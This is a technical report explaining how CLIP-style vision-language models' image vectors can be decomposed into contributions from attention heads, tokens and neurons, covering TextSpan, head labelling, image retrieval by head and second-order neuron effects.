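# Locating concepts inside CLIP-style vision-language models, and using them to edit and segment

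## How a CLIP model's image vector can be taken apart

A CLIP-style model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that score how well a picture matches a piece of writing. OpenAI released the original, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), in 2021, and open copies and variants followed. People use these models to classify photographs without task-specific training, search image collections and outline objects, and as parts of image generators.

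Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the score measures how closely the two vectors point the same way. Anything the model detects in a picture, including the object, the background, the colours and any written words, can affect the score only through the image vector. Locating a concept means finding the components that carry it. A component is any part of the network whose contribution a researcher can measure, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron, or a feature that a second network has learned to extract.

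Because of the architecture, a CLIP model's image vector is a sum whose terms can be written down. This lets researchers find the components that represent the background and switch them off, so that the model relies less on water when it has to recognise a waterbird. They can also trace the image-text similarity score back to parts of the picture, which gives a rough outline of the object.

### Training on matched images and captions

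Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. At each training step, an image encoder and a text encoder turn a batch of N pairs into N image vectors and N text vectors. Each encoder ends with a linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) that maps its vectors into a shared space. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

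Only N of these N × N combinations are real pairs. For each image, a softmax function turns the N similarities, multiplied by a learned scale factor, into probabilities over the captions, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true caption's probability. The same calculation is repeated for each caption over the images. The model is trained to minimize the mean of the two losses, which is called contrastive training. With a batch of 32,768 pairs, one training step covers more than a billion combinations.

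The objective rewards any cue that helps match pictures with their captions. If camels nearly always stand on sand, sand helps find the picture for a caption about a camel, and the loss does nothing to separate the animal from its usual surroundings.

To classify a picture, one writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "A photo of a dog", encodes the captions, and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. The best original CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object classes, which equalled the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

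The wording of a text affects CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Some names are also ambiguous on their own, such as "crane", which ImageNet uses for both the machine and the bird. A text vector is therefore an imperfect stand-in for a concept, including when texts later serve as labels for parts of the network.

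### The vision transformer

Most work on locating concepts uses CLIP models whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT), a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A ViT cuts an image of H by W pixels into patches of P by P pixels, giving HW/P² patches. The running example here is ViT-L/14, the "large" model with 14-pixel patches. It divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches.

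Each patch becomes a token, a vector of 1,024 numbers, to which the model adds a learned code for the patch's position. A class token joins the 256 patch tokens. It starts out the same for every image and gathers information as it passes through the network. Its final state, projected down to 768 numbers, is the image vector.

ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which is a small neural network. The attention block has 16 heads. For each token, a head linearly transforms the vectors of all 257 tokens, averages them using weights it computes for that token, and adds the result to the token's vector. The MLP block processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only in the attention heads. Each of the MLP block's 4,096 neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector, applies a nonlinear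 function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the token's vector.

The network adds each block's output to the token's vector rather than replacing the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper studies language models, but vision transformers have the same structure.

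### The image vector as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied this to CLIP. Follow the class token from bottom to top. It begins as a starting vector z(0). In layer l the attention block adds a vector a(l) and the MLP block adds a vector m(l). At the end, the projection matrix P maps the total into the space that images share with text. Since P is linear, projecting the total is the same as projecting every term and adding up:

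image vector = P z(0) + Σₗ P a(l) + Σₗ P m(l)

Each attention term can be split further, into one term per head. The usual implementation of an attention layer joins its heads' outputs into one long vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that multiplying each head's output by its own section of that matrix and adding the results gives exactly the same answer. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) rewrites CLIP's attention in this way to interpret heads from their weights alone.

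A head's output is itself a weighted sum over tokens, so what attention adds to the class token in layer l is:

a(l) = Σₕ Σᵢ α(i,l,h) W(l,h) z(i,l−1)

Here z(i,l−1) is the state of token i as it enters the layer, and α(i,l,h) is the weight that head h gives to token i when it updates the class token. For each head these weights add up to 1. The matrix W(l,h) determines what the head carries over from a token, and in what form. Projecting a single term gives the basic unit of the whole method:

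c(i,l,h) = P α(i,l,h) W(l,h) z(i,l−1)

This is the contribution that token i makes to the image vector through head h of layer l. ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens (256 patches and the class token, which also attends to itself). One picture therefore gives 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 of these vectors, each 768 numbers long, plus the 24 MLP terms and the starting term.

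Researchers add the 98,688 vectors up in groups rather than inspecting them one at a time. Summing over the tokens for a given layer and head gives that head's contribution to the image vector, which yields 384 vectors, one per head. Summing over layers and heads for a given token gives that token's contribution, which yields 257 vectors, 256 of them for patches of the picture. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) still uses this method, with the same 384 heads of a ViT-L/14.

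All these vectors lie in the space that images share with text, so we can take the dot product of any of them with the text vector for, say, "a photo of a dog". Each result is that term's contribution to the dot product of the whole image vector with the text vector, and the contributions add up to that total. If the text vectors have equal length, ranking the classes for a given image by this total gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity.

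CLIP's training compared only whole image vectors with captions, so it did not directly train a single head's term to resemble the text for whatever that head carries. One way to test whether it does is TextSpan, an algorithm that picks text descriptions for a head's output. The terms are also not necessarily independent, even though they are summed, because the attention weights and token states in c(i,l,h) are complicated nonlinear functions of the image and of everything computed in earlier layers. The decomposition shows exactly what each term contributes to the output, but not how that term was produced.

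The derivation applies to the plain vision transformer. Variants with window attention need a different one, according to *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024).

### Layer normalisation

The equations above leave out one operation, layer normalisation, which the network applies before every block and before the final projection. It subtracts the mean μ of a vector x's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by learned numbers γ and adds learned numbers β.

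LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. The division keeps the terms from passing through separately, because σ depends on the whole vector.

Gandelsman and colleagues handle the final normalisation by running the image through the network and recording μ and σ, which are then constants for that image. They include the multiplying factor γ/√(σ² + ε) in the matrix P and divide the remaining offset equally among all the c(i,l,h). The normalisation before each attention block only changes the input to a head, so LN(z) replaces z in the formula. With these changes, the terms again add up to the true image vector.

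That sum doesn't show exactly what the output would be if a component were missing, because removing the component would also change σ, which the sum holds fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small, a language model. For every attention head, they compared the effect estimated with a frozen scale to the true effect, found by subtracting the head's output and normalising again. The two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect (95% interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, the difference was zero.

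That figure probably overstates the problem for CLIP classification. A wrong σ rescales everything in the image vector except the part that comes from β, and rescaling a whole vector doesn't change the ranking of the classes. Still, the GPT-2 result is a reason to treat a head's contribution as an estimate of the effect of removing it, and to check that estimate by removing the head.

### Direct, second-order and indirect effects

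Everything so far concerns the direct effect, which is what a component adds to the final image vector without passing through later layers. It leaves out how a component in layer 10, for example, also changes the input to layers 11 to 24.

Counting only direct effects hardly matters for a head in the last layer, but it matters a great deal for neurons. A neuron acts on all 257 tokens, but the projection takes only the class token, so whatever the neuron adds to the 256 patch tokens has no direct effect. It can reach the output only if a later attention head carries it to the class token. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) therefore defines a second-order effect, which is what a neuron adds to the final image vector through later attention heads only. The calculation treats the attention weights as fixed and ignores routes through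 later MLP blocks.

The indirect effect is the broadest of these measures. A researcher alters the component, reruns the rest of the network, and records the whole change in the output, by every route. (Writers on causal inference would call this the total effect.) It is the best measure of what happens when a component is broken, but it can mislead about what the component normally does, because later layers may compensate for the loss, a behaviour called self-repair.

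In the 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues tested ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model with 12 layers. When they removed the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they instead removed the neurons' indirect effects, which cover more routes, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. In the second experiment, the later layers could adjust to the removal.

In these experiments, "removing" a component means mean-ablating it, which replaces its contribution with its average over a dataset. This keeps what the component adds to every image and discards what varies between images. Setting the contribution to zero would also discard the constant part, and could move the image vector to a region that image vectors don't normally occupy. Mean-ablating a direct effect doesn't require rerunning the network, because one can replace the term in the sum with its average, add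 up the terms again, and classify the image from the result.

### Which layers matter directly

Each picture has 98,688 terms, so it would help to know which can be ignored. In the 2023 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated direct effects in three models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, all trained on the public LAION-2B dataset. They computed both the averages and the accuracies on the ImageNet validation set. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent; "class-token terms" are the c(i,l,h) in which the class token attends to itself.

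| Model | Unaltered | All MLP terms averaged | Class-token terms averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

On ViT-L/14, replacing the direct effects of all 24 MLP blocks with their averages lowers accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12%. The smallest model loses about three points. The class token's attention to itself has a similarly small effect, so nearly all the information that separates ImageNet classes enters the image vector through attention to the patches.

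The experimenters ran the same test on attention layers. Starting from the bottom, they replaced the direct effects of more and more layers with their averages. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, then collapsed. In ViT-L/14, those layers hold 64 heads, and considering only those heads reduces the number of vectors per picture from 98,688 to 16,448. Later studies of heads therefore concentrate on these.

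The MLP blocks and the first 20 layers still matter, because they produce the token states that the late heads collect. The ablation leaves those states intact, since it alters only the final sum. The 29.6% in the neuron experiment shows how much can depend on components with hardly any direct effect. The ablation test also measures only how well the model tells ImageNet's object classes apart, so a term that carries the mood of a scene or the age of a person could appear dispensable.

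### Two meanings of "where"

In c(i,l,h), the layer l and head h identify where in the network a contribution arises, and the token i identifies where in the picture it comes from. The literature uses "locate" and "localise" for both, so this report always calls the location in the picture the image region. In a photograph of a duck on a pond, the pond's location in the network might be a handful of heads in the last four layers, while its image region is the set of patches that show water. Removing a shortcut requires finding the heads, and drawing an outline requires finding the patches. Keeping both the head and token indices makes it possible to map which image regions a single head draws on for a given text.

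The indices l and h identify a head exactly, but the index i identifies an image region only loosely. Token i starts out as patch i, but more than 20 layers of attention may have mixed in information from across the image before a late head uses it. The term c(i,l,h) measures the contribution that came through position i, which usually, but not always, reflects what patch i shows.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem found in many vision transformers, where a few patch tokens develop abnormally large norms, mostly in areas with little detail, such as plain background. These tokens lose the content of their own patch, hold information about the whole image instead, and attract much of the class token's attention. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they appear after the MLP block of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons seem to cause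 them.

In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions, a simple classifier that used only one of the outsized tokens reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet. This was close to the 85.6% reached with the class token and far above the 73.3% reached with a token from the middle of the picture. A map of token contributions can therefore highlight a patch of empty sky because the model has stored a summary of the picture there.

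The model needs that storage. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the responsible neurons, ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy dropped by about 20%. When they moved the activity to an extra token outside the picture, accuracy stayed at 71.3% and the outsized patches disappeared. Researchers were still working on the problem in late 2026, when *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) looked for ways to keep local and global information apart in already trained models. Contributions by token are still usable. For each patch, *TraceCLIP* (2026) takes what the patch adds to the class token within a layer and sums it over the heads. It then uses the sum as a description of that image region, comparing it directly with text.

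## Labelling attention heads with text

Each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 adds its own vector to the image vector. To find out what information a head carries, one can look at how its vector changes from image to image and find texts whose vectors point along those changes. If a head's output moves far towards "a photo taken at night" whenever the scene is dark, the head probably carries information about lighting. TextSpan, Gandelsman and colleagues' 2023 algorithm, automates this search.

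### The TextSpan algorithm

TextSpan takes one head at a time and looks for a small set T of texts that together account for most of the variation in its output. Write cₖ for the head's contribution to the image vector of picture k, and c̄ for the average contribution over K pictures. The variance that the set explains is

V(T) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Proj_T(cₖ − c̄)‖²

where Proj_T keeps the part of a vector that a weighted sum of the text vectors in T can reproduce, and drops the rest. If T could contain any directions at all, principal component analysis (PCA) would give the exact answer, namely the directions along which the outputs vary most. With a fixed stock of texts no such formula exists, and there are far too many possible sets to try them all. The algorithm therefore picks one text at a time:

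1. Run K pictures through the model and stack the head's K contributions as the rows of a matrix C.
2. Encode a pool of M candidate texts, project each text vector onto the space that the rows of C span, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix R.
3. Compute the dot product of every row of R with every row of C. Each text now has K numbers, one per picture.
4. Pick the text whose K numbers have the largest variance and add it to the list. Call its vector r.
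5. Remove r's direction from every row x of both C and R, by replacing x with x − (⟨x, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r.
6. Return to step 3 until the list holds m texts.

A text vector describes a whole picture, and much of that description lies outside the range of any single head, so step 2 uses a projection to keep only the part that the head could produce. Step 4 compares variances, so anything the head adds equally to every picture doesn't affect the choice. Step 5 makes each new text account for variation that the earlier texts did not explain.

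Engineers in signal processing have long used procedures of this kind under the name of matching pursuit. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, proved that TextSpan picks the same texts as Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit, an algorithm from 2006, provided that both start from the same projected texts and use the same selection rule. (The older algorithm ranks candidates by the sum of absolute dot products instead of the variance.)

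### A worked example

Suppose a head's output has only two dimensions, and four pictures give the outputs (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) after we subtract the average. The pool contains three texts.

| Text | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after removing "red" | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 4.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "warm" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.06 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
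| "round" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

The dot products of "warm" with the four outputs are 2.4, −2.4, 0.6 and −0.6, and the mean of their squares is 3.06. "Red" has the highest mean square, 4.5, so it is picked first. Removing its direction sets the first coordinate to zero, so the outputs become (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "warm" becomes (0, 0.6).

TextSpan picks "round" second, although "warm" started with six times as much variance, because "red" had already explained nearly everything that "warm" could explain. TextSpan skips near-synonyms in this way.

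What remains of "warm" points in the same direction as "round", and TextSpan prefers "round" only because it doesn't rescale the remainder to its original length. The choice doesn't change V(T), since "red" and either text together explain the full variance of 5, but it does affect how a reader interprets the head. Without "round" in the pool, the algorithm would have picked "warm" for a direction that contains no redness, and the reader would have taken the head for a detector of warm colours. The further down the list a text is, the more of its original vector the earlier rounds may have removed, so the first few texts deserve the most trust.

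A text also describes only one end of an axis. The pictures at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) contribute equally to the variance along "red", but the second lies in the opposite direction from "red". We can't learn from the list what the pictures at that end have in common.

### The pool of candidate texts

TextSpan can pick only from the pool of texts it is given. To build the pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general characteristics of images, one property at a time, and gave examples such as "Warm indoor scene". They then asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed, including further colours and letters, and ended up with 3,498 sentences. These additions affect the results, because letters can take all top five places for a head that responds to writing only if the pool contains plenty of them.

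They compared this pool with three others:

- the 3,498 most common English words, according to a count of Google's Trillion Word Corpus;
- 3,498 random vectors with no text behind them;
- 28,767 sentences from ChatGPT about particular ImageNet classes, for which the prompt asked for 40 characteristics that hold for almost all pictures of a class, without naming the class.

To score a pool of texts, the researchers ran TextSpan on all 64 late heads and replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto the chosen texts. They mean-ablated all other terms of the image vector, then measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with 10 to 60 texts per head.

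With 60 texts per head from the general pool, accuracy was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the unaltered model. Averaging the MLP terms alone lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, so the texts account for only part of the drop. The general pool did better than both the common words and the random vectors at every list length. The class-specific pool did better still with short lists and about the same with 60 texts, but it had an advantage because its sentences described the classes in the test.

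The 72.77% is weaker evidence than it looks. A head in ViT-L/14 has an internal width of 64 (1,024 numbers divided among 16 heads), so its output varies in only about 64 of the 768 dimensions. Sixty different directions can cover almost all of that space, whatever texts they are paired with. Generated sentences also beat random vectors in short lists, which is better evidence about the texts because the choice of directions matters there.

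The choice of images also affects the result. *From Weights to Concepts* objects that TextSpan needs a large image collection and that its descriptions inherit the biases of that collection. For example, the output of a head that distinguishes handwriting styles would hardly vary across a set of animal photographs, so its list would describe something else. The 2026 paper's alternative, SITH, uses no images. It applies singular value decomposition to the matrix W(l,h), which determines what a head carries over from a token, to get 64 output directions per head. It then describes each direction with a few concepts from ConceptNet, a public network of everyday terms.

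On the same ViT-L/14, SITH and TextSpan give similar descriptions of several heads. TextSpan's top texts for head 7 of layer 22 include a winter wonderland, springtime blooms and autumn leaves, and SITH describes that head's strongest direction with "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For head 4 of layer 20, TextSpan picks pictures with a pair of subjects, five subjects and a trio of friends, while SITH finds a direction for "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos". TextSpan starts from the heads' outputs on photographs and SITH from their weights, so the agreement is good evidence that these roles belong to the heads and don't merely come from the photographs. However, both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder to supply the words.

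### Heads with and without a clear role

The table shows three of the top five texts for eleven heads of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. L22.H8 means head 8 of layer 22. Counting starts at zero, so the last four of the 24 layers are layers 20 to 23. The first eight labels come from Gandelsman and colleagues.

| Head | Label | Three of its top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color"; "Minimalist white backdrop"; "Image with a red color" |
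| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects"; "An image of the number 3"; "The number fifteen" |
| L22.H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V"; the same with D; the same with X |
| L21.H11 | Geo-locations | "Picture taken in Cyprus"; "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada"; "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" |
| L22.H2 | Locations | "Urban subway station"; "Cozy home interior"; "Tranquil boating on a lake" |
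| L22.H1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch"; "An oval"; "A sphere" |
| L22.H6 | Animals | "Curious wildlife"; "Image with a dragonfly"; "An image with cats" |
| L22.H3 | Objects | "A jacket"; "A scarf"; "A table" |
| L20.H3 | None evident | "Image snapped in Spain"; "An image of a Preschool Teacher"; "A breeze" |
| L21.H5 | None evident | "A photograph of a big object"; "Reflective landscape"; "Burst of motion" |
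| L23.H9 | None evident | "Ornate cathedral"; "Image with a seagull"; "A clover" |

The letters head, L22.H8, has about as clear a role as any head. Basile and colleagues tested how concentrated each head's role is by describing only its first principal component, the direction along which its output varies most. For the letters head, this gave nearly the same texts as TextSpan had picked from the whole output.

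For other heads the two descriptions differed, so their roles seem to spread over several directions. In the late layers of the large vision transformers that Basile and colleagues measured, the first principal component accounts for only about 10% of a head's variance on average. No other direction can account for more, so a list of five texts can describe at most about half of an average late head's variance.

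Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations for heads such as L20.H3. The head may have no coherent property, the pool of descriptions may lack the right one, or several heads may have a clear role only when their outputs are considered together.

Any fixed pool may lack the right description for a direction. *From Weights to Concepts* gives the example of a direction that represents a red apple. If the pool doesn't contain that phrase, the nearest texts may be just "apple" or "red". The larger pool of class-specific sentences didn't improve accuracy at 60 texts per head, but that test measures how much of the head's output the texts cover, not how well they describe it.

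*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* supports the idea of joint roles. In Swin and MaxViT, two vision transformers with other kinds of attention, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi found components that hardly responded to any image property on their own but encoded properties well in combination. A single head can also encode several concepts. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that this must happen in CLIP models built on the older ResNet design, because they have few attention heads compared with the number of concepts they learn. The same argument may also apply to a model with 64 late heads, since that is also a small number.

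An incoherent TextSpan list does not prove that the head is incoherent, because TextSpan itself may cause some of the incoherence. It favours texts unlike those already chosen, and a list of unlike texts is hard to sum up. Gentile and colleagues, who developed SITH, found a trade-off between coherence and coverage in their experiments. When they took the concepts closest to a direction, the lists were coherent but covered only a small part of it. When they instead picked concepts greedily to cover what remained, as TextSpan does, the lists covered the direction well but often mixed unrelated concepts. Their own selection rule adds a bonus for candidates that resemble the concepts already chosen, and keeps most of the coherence and coverage.

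### From a list of texts to one label

TextSpan outputs a list of text descriptions for each head, and a person reads the list and chooses a label such as "colours". Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads by hand and used the labels to decide which heads to switch off in their test on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to label most of the attention heads. They labelled five heads by hand, included these in the prompt as examples, and asked ChatGPT to label each remaining head from its list of five texts. Then they checked by hand how many of each head's texts fitted its label. In the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, 56% of the heads had at least three texts that fitted.

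Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, later used three language models to check the texts and counted a text as fitting only if all three agreed. They call the number of fitting texts a head's Concept Consistency Score. On 100 texts from three CLIP models, the language models' verdicts closely matched those of one of the researchers, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). For the same ViT-L/14, 84% of the heads now had at least three fitting texts, a large increase given that all three language models had to agree.

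Vague labels may explain some of it. Of the 21 heads in this model for which all five texts fitted, four are labelled "Descriptive", "Descriptions" or "Visual". Almost any text about a picture fits such a label, so a full score is uninformative. Two of the four are L21.H5, whose texts in the 2023 paper range from a facial expression to typography, and L23.H9, whose texts range from a cathedral to a clover. The judges can be right about every text even when the label is useless. Comparing them with a human rater can't reveal this, because the human answered the same question.

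Labels can also be too broad. Basile and colleagues describe L22.H11, the "colours" head, as specialised in shades of grey. Four of its top five texts concern grey, white, sepia or black-and-white pictures, and the last mentions red. Perhaps the head measures how colourful a picture is, and most of these texts describe the colourless end of the scale. L22.H3 is labelled "objects", but its top five texts include a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and legs, so "clothing" would have been a reasonable guess.

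The texts for L23.H10 describe both the number of things in a picture and written numerals, which a vision model has to recognise in quite different ways. Basile and colleagues found that this head responds strongly to MNIST and SVHN, which are datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers. A user who saw only the label "counting" would overlook that response to numerals.

In the 2025 labelling, at least ten of the 64 heads are labelled "Locations". One of them is L20.H0. Three of its top five texts in the 2023 paper were about places (Hungary, New England and the English countryside), but the other two were about a futuristic technological concept and playful siblings. Switching off every head with that label will therefore remove other things too.

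Another approach is to start from a concept and rank the heads for it, which avoids giving each head a single label. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a property with a few examples, such as "sea", "beach", "forest" and "desert" for location. They project both a component's contribution and the whole image vector onto the space these texts span, then score the component by the correlation between the two projections. The same head can therefore score well for both location and colour. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, use a similar method on models that generate text. They run matching pursuit with a word list for a single concept and rank the heads by the share of variance the list explains. In Mistral-7B, a language model, they reversed the sign of the output of the eight highest-ranked heads for country names. The model got noticeably worse at trivia questions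 whose answer was a country, while its performance on other questions fell more slowly.

### Retrieving images with a single head

A quick way to check a head's label is to search an image collection, using the head's contribution as the image vector, and look at the pictures returned.

The search can start from a text. One computes the dot product of the text vector with the head's contribution for every picture in the collection, then looks at the pictures with the highest values. Gandelsman and colleagues did this on the ImageNet validation set for the top ten texts of each of three randomly chosen late heads, and in most cases the top pictures matched the text. This tests the individual texts more than the head's label. If the top pictures for "A photo with the letter V" show a V, the text fits the direction, but the head may also carry things other than letters.

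Searching with a picture gives a better idea of the head as a whole, because no text is involved. The search takes the dot product of the head's contribution for the query picture with its contribution for every other picture. In one example from the 2023 paper, a colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, and the counting head returned pictures with two objects for the same query. CLIP-InterpreT, a tool that Madasu and colleagues released with their 2024 study, offers this search for six CLIP models. For a photograph of pandas, a colour head in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 finds pictures with similar colours, while an animal head finds other animals. The tool can also add up the contributions of all heads with the same label and search with the sum.

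Balasubramanian and colleagues searched for images in the same way, using groups of components. With a photo of a leopard-print handbag as the query, the components that scored highest for pattern returned images of leopards, and those that scored highest for fabric returned other bags of similar glossy material. The researchers adjusted the number of components for each query until the results resembled the query image in the intended respect, so these examples show the method at its best.

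Even when one head gives good results for a concept, other heads may represent it too. When the same researchers searched for "forest" and "beach" with the components of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, a large share of them returned suitable pictures. Testing whether a head is special therefore requires running the same query with other heads.

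## Finding concepts in neurons and learned features

The 64 late heads of ViT-L/14 mostly represent broad properties such as colour or place. Finding narrower concepts, such as yachts or falling snow, requires examining smaller components. The model's 24 MLP blocks have 4,096 neurons each, for a total of 98,304, or about 1,500 for every late head.

Researchers studied CLIP's neurons before they studied its heads. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reported neurons that respond to the same concept in different forms, such as a picture of a thing and its written name. Researchers usually find such neurons by collecting the images that activate a neuron most and looking for what they have in common. This method shows what makes the neuron fire, but not how its firing affects the image vector.

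### Why the tools for heads fail on neurons

The direct effects of neurons hardly vary between images, so TextSpan has little to describe. Self-repair distorts the indirect effects. Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) report that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so when one is removed, the others compensate. There are also far too many neurons to label by hand.

The second-order effect, which counts only what a neuron adds through later attention heads, avoids the first two problems.

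### Deriving the second-order effect

Take one neuron in layer l. When it fires on token i with activation p(i), it adds the vector p(i) w to that token, where w is a fixed vector of learned weights. A head h in a later layer k then multiplies the token's vector by the attention weight α(i,k,h) and the matrix W(k,h), and adds the result to the class token. Finally, the projection P maps the class token into the space shared with text. If we hold the attention weights fixed, every step is linear, so we can follow the neuron's share separately from everything else in the token:

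φ = Σₖ Σₕ s(k,h) · P W(k,h) w, where s(k,h) = Σᵢ p(i) α(i,k,h)

The vector P W(k,h) w depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every picture. The picture affects only the number s(k,h), which is large when the neuron fires on the tokens that the head attends to most.

Suppose a picture has three tokens, on which the neuron's activations are 2, 0 and 1. One later head gives the tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its s is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2. A second head, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, has an s of 1.0. The second-order effect is 1.2 times the first head's fixed vector plus 1.0 times the second head's.

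In ViT-B/32, only two attention layers, each with 12 heads, come after layer 9 (counting from zero). The second-order effect of a neuron in layer 9 is therefore always a mixture of the same 24 vectors. If those vectors point in similar directions, the effect will stay close to a single line for any image.

Gandelsman and colleagues left a neuron's influence on attention weights and on later neurons for future work.

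### Rare effects along one direction

Gandelsman and colleagues computed these effects for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They calculated the averages from about 5,000 ImageNet training images and measured accuracy on the validation set. Neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, mattered most. This makes sense if the late heads use the neurons' outputs. In a ViT-L/14, the largest drop in accuracy was smaller, and more layers contributed.

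To see how often a neuron matters, the researchers ranked the images by the size of its effect. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the effect with its average on all images except those where it was largest, but dropped significantly when they replaced it on only the 100 images with the largest effects. They concluded that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images.

They also tested whether one direction is enough to describe a neuron's effect. They computed the first principal component, r, of the neuron's effects on the images where those effects were largest. They then replaced its effect on every image with x r + b, where b is the neuron's average effect and x is a number that depends on the image. Accuracy barely fell, even when they replaced the effects of every neuron in a layer at once.

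In layer 9, ablating the second-order effects lowered accuracy more than ablating the indirect effects. The first principal component in that layer explains 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects but only 11.0% in the indirect effects. One direction therefore describes a second-order effect much better than an indirect one, but it still leaves about half the variance in the second-order effects unexplained. The approximation may preserve accuracy because much of the unexplained variance is unrelated to ImageNet classes, or because the errors of thousands of neurons partly cancel. For an individual neuron, r is best read as a summary of its strongest effects.

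### From a direction to words

Since r lies in the space shared with text, a weighted sum of text vectors can approximate it:

r ≈ γ₁ t₁ + γ₂ t₂ + … + γₘ tₘ

Finding a few texts that do this well is called sparse coding. Gandelsman and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit. Like TextSpan, this method picks texts one at a time, but it picks the best match to r and recalculates all the weights after each choice. A negative weight means the neuron pushes the image vector away from the text.

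For each of five neurons in layer 9, the table shows the four main words from the 30,000 most common English words and two of the main texts from about 28,000 generated image descriptions. A minus sign marks a negative weight.

| Neuron | Common words | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | falling snowflakes; a holiday service |
| 391 | woodworking, −swelling, cedar, heirloom | a traditional wooden sled; a wooden cutting board |
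| 1517 | bus, −filings, −percussion, wheelchairs | a chair with a foot pedal control; graffiti on a train |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | a lime garnish; a melting popsicle |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | a stretch limousine; a Bullmastiff's neck folds |

Some of these are easy to understand. "Cosmopolitan", which looks out of place at first, is the name of a cocktail. Neuron 2914 is the paper's main example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated concepts. The images on which it has the largest effects show both cars and boats, and its words include "yacht" and "cabriolet".

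With 128 texts per neuron, the approximations nearly restored the original accuracy. As with TextSpan's 60 texts per head, this is little evidence that the labels are right, because that many directions can reproduce most of any vector in a 512-dimensional space. A neuron's list can also mix meanings because the pool lacks a text that fits better, as can happen with heads. Suppose r is (0.8, 0.6), "yacht" is (1, 0) and "cabriolet" is (0, 1). The algorithm will return both words. If the pool also contained "luxury vehicle" at (0.8, 0.6), the algorithm would return only that text, and the same neuron would seem to have a single meaning.

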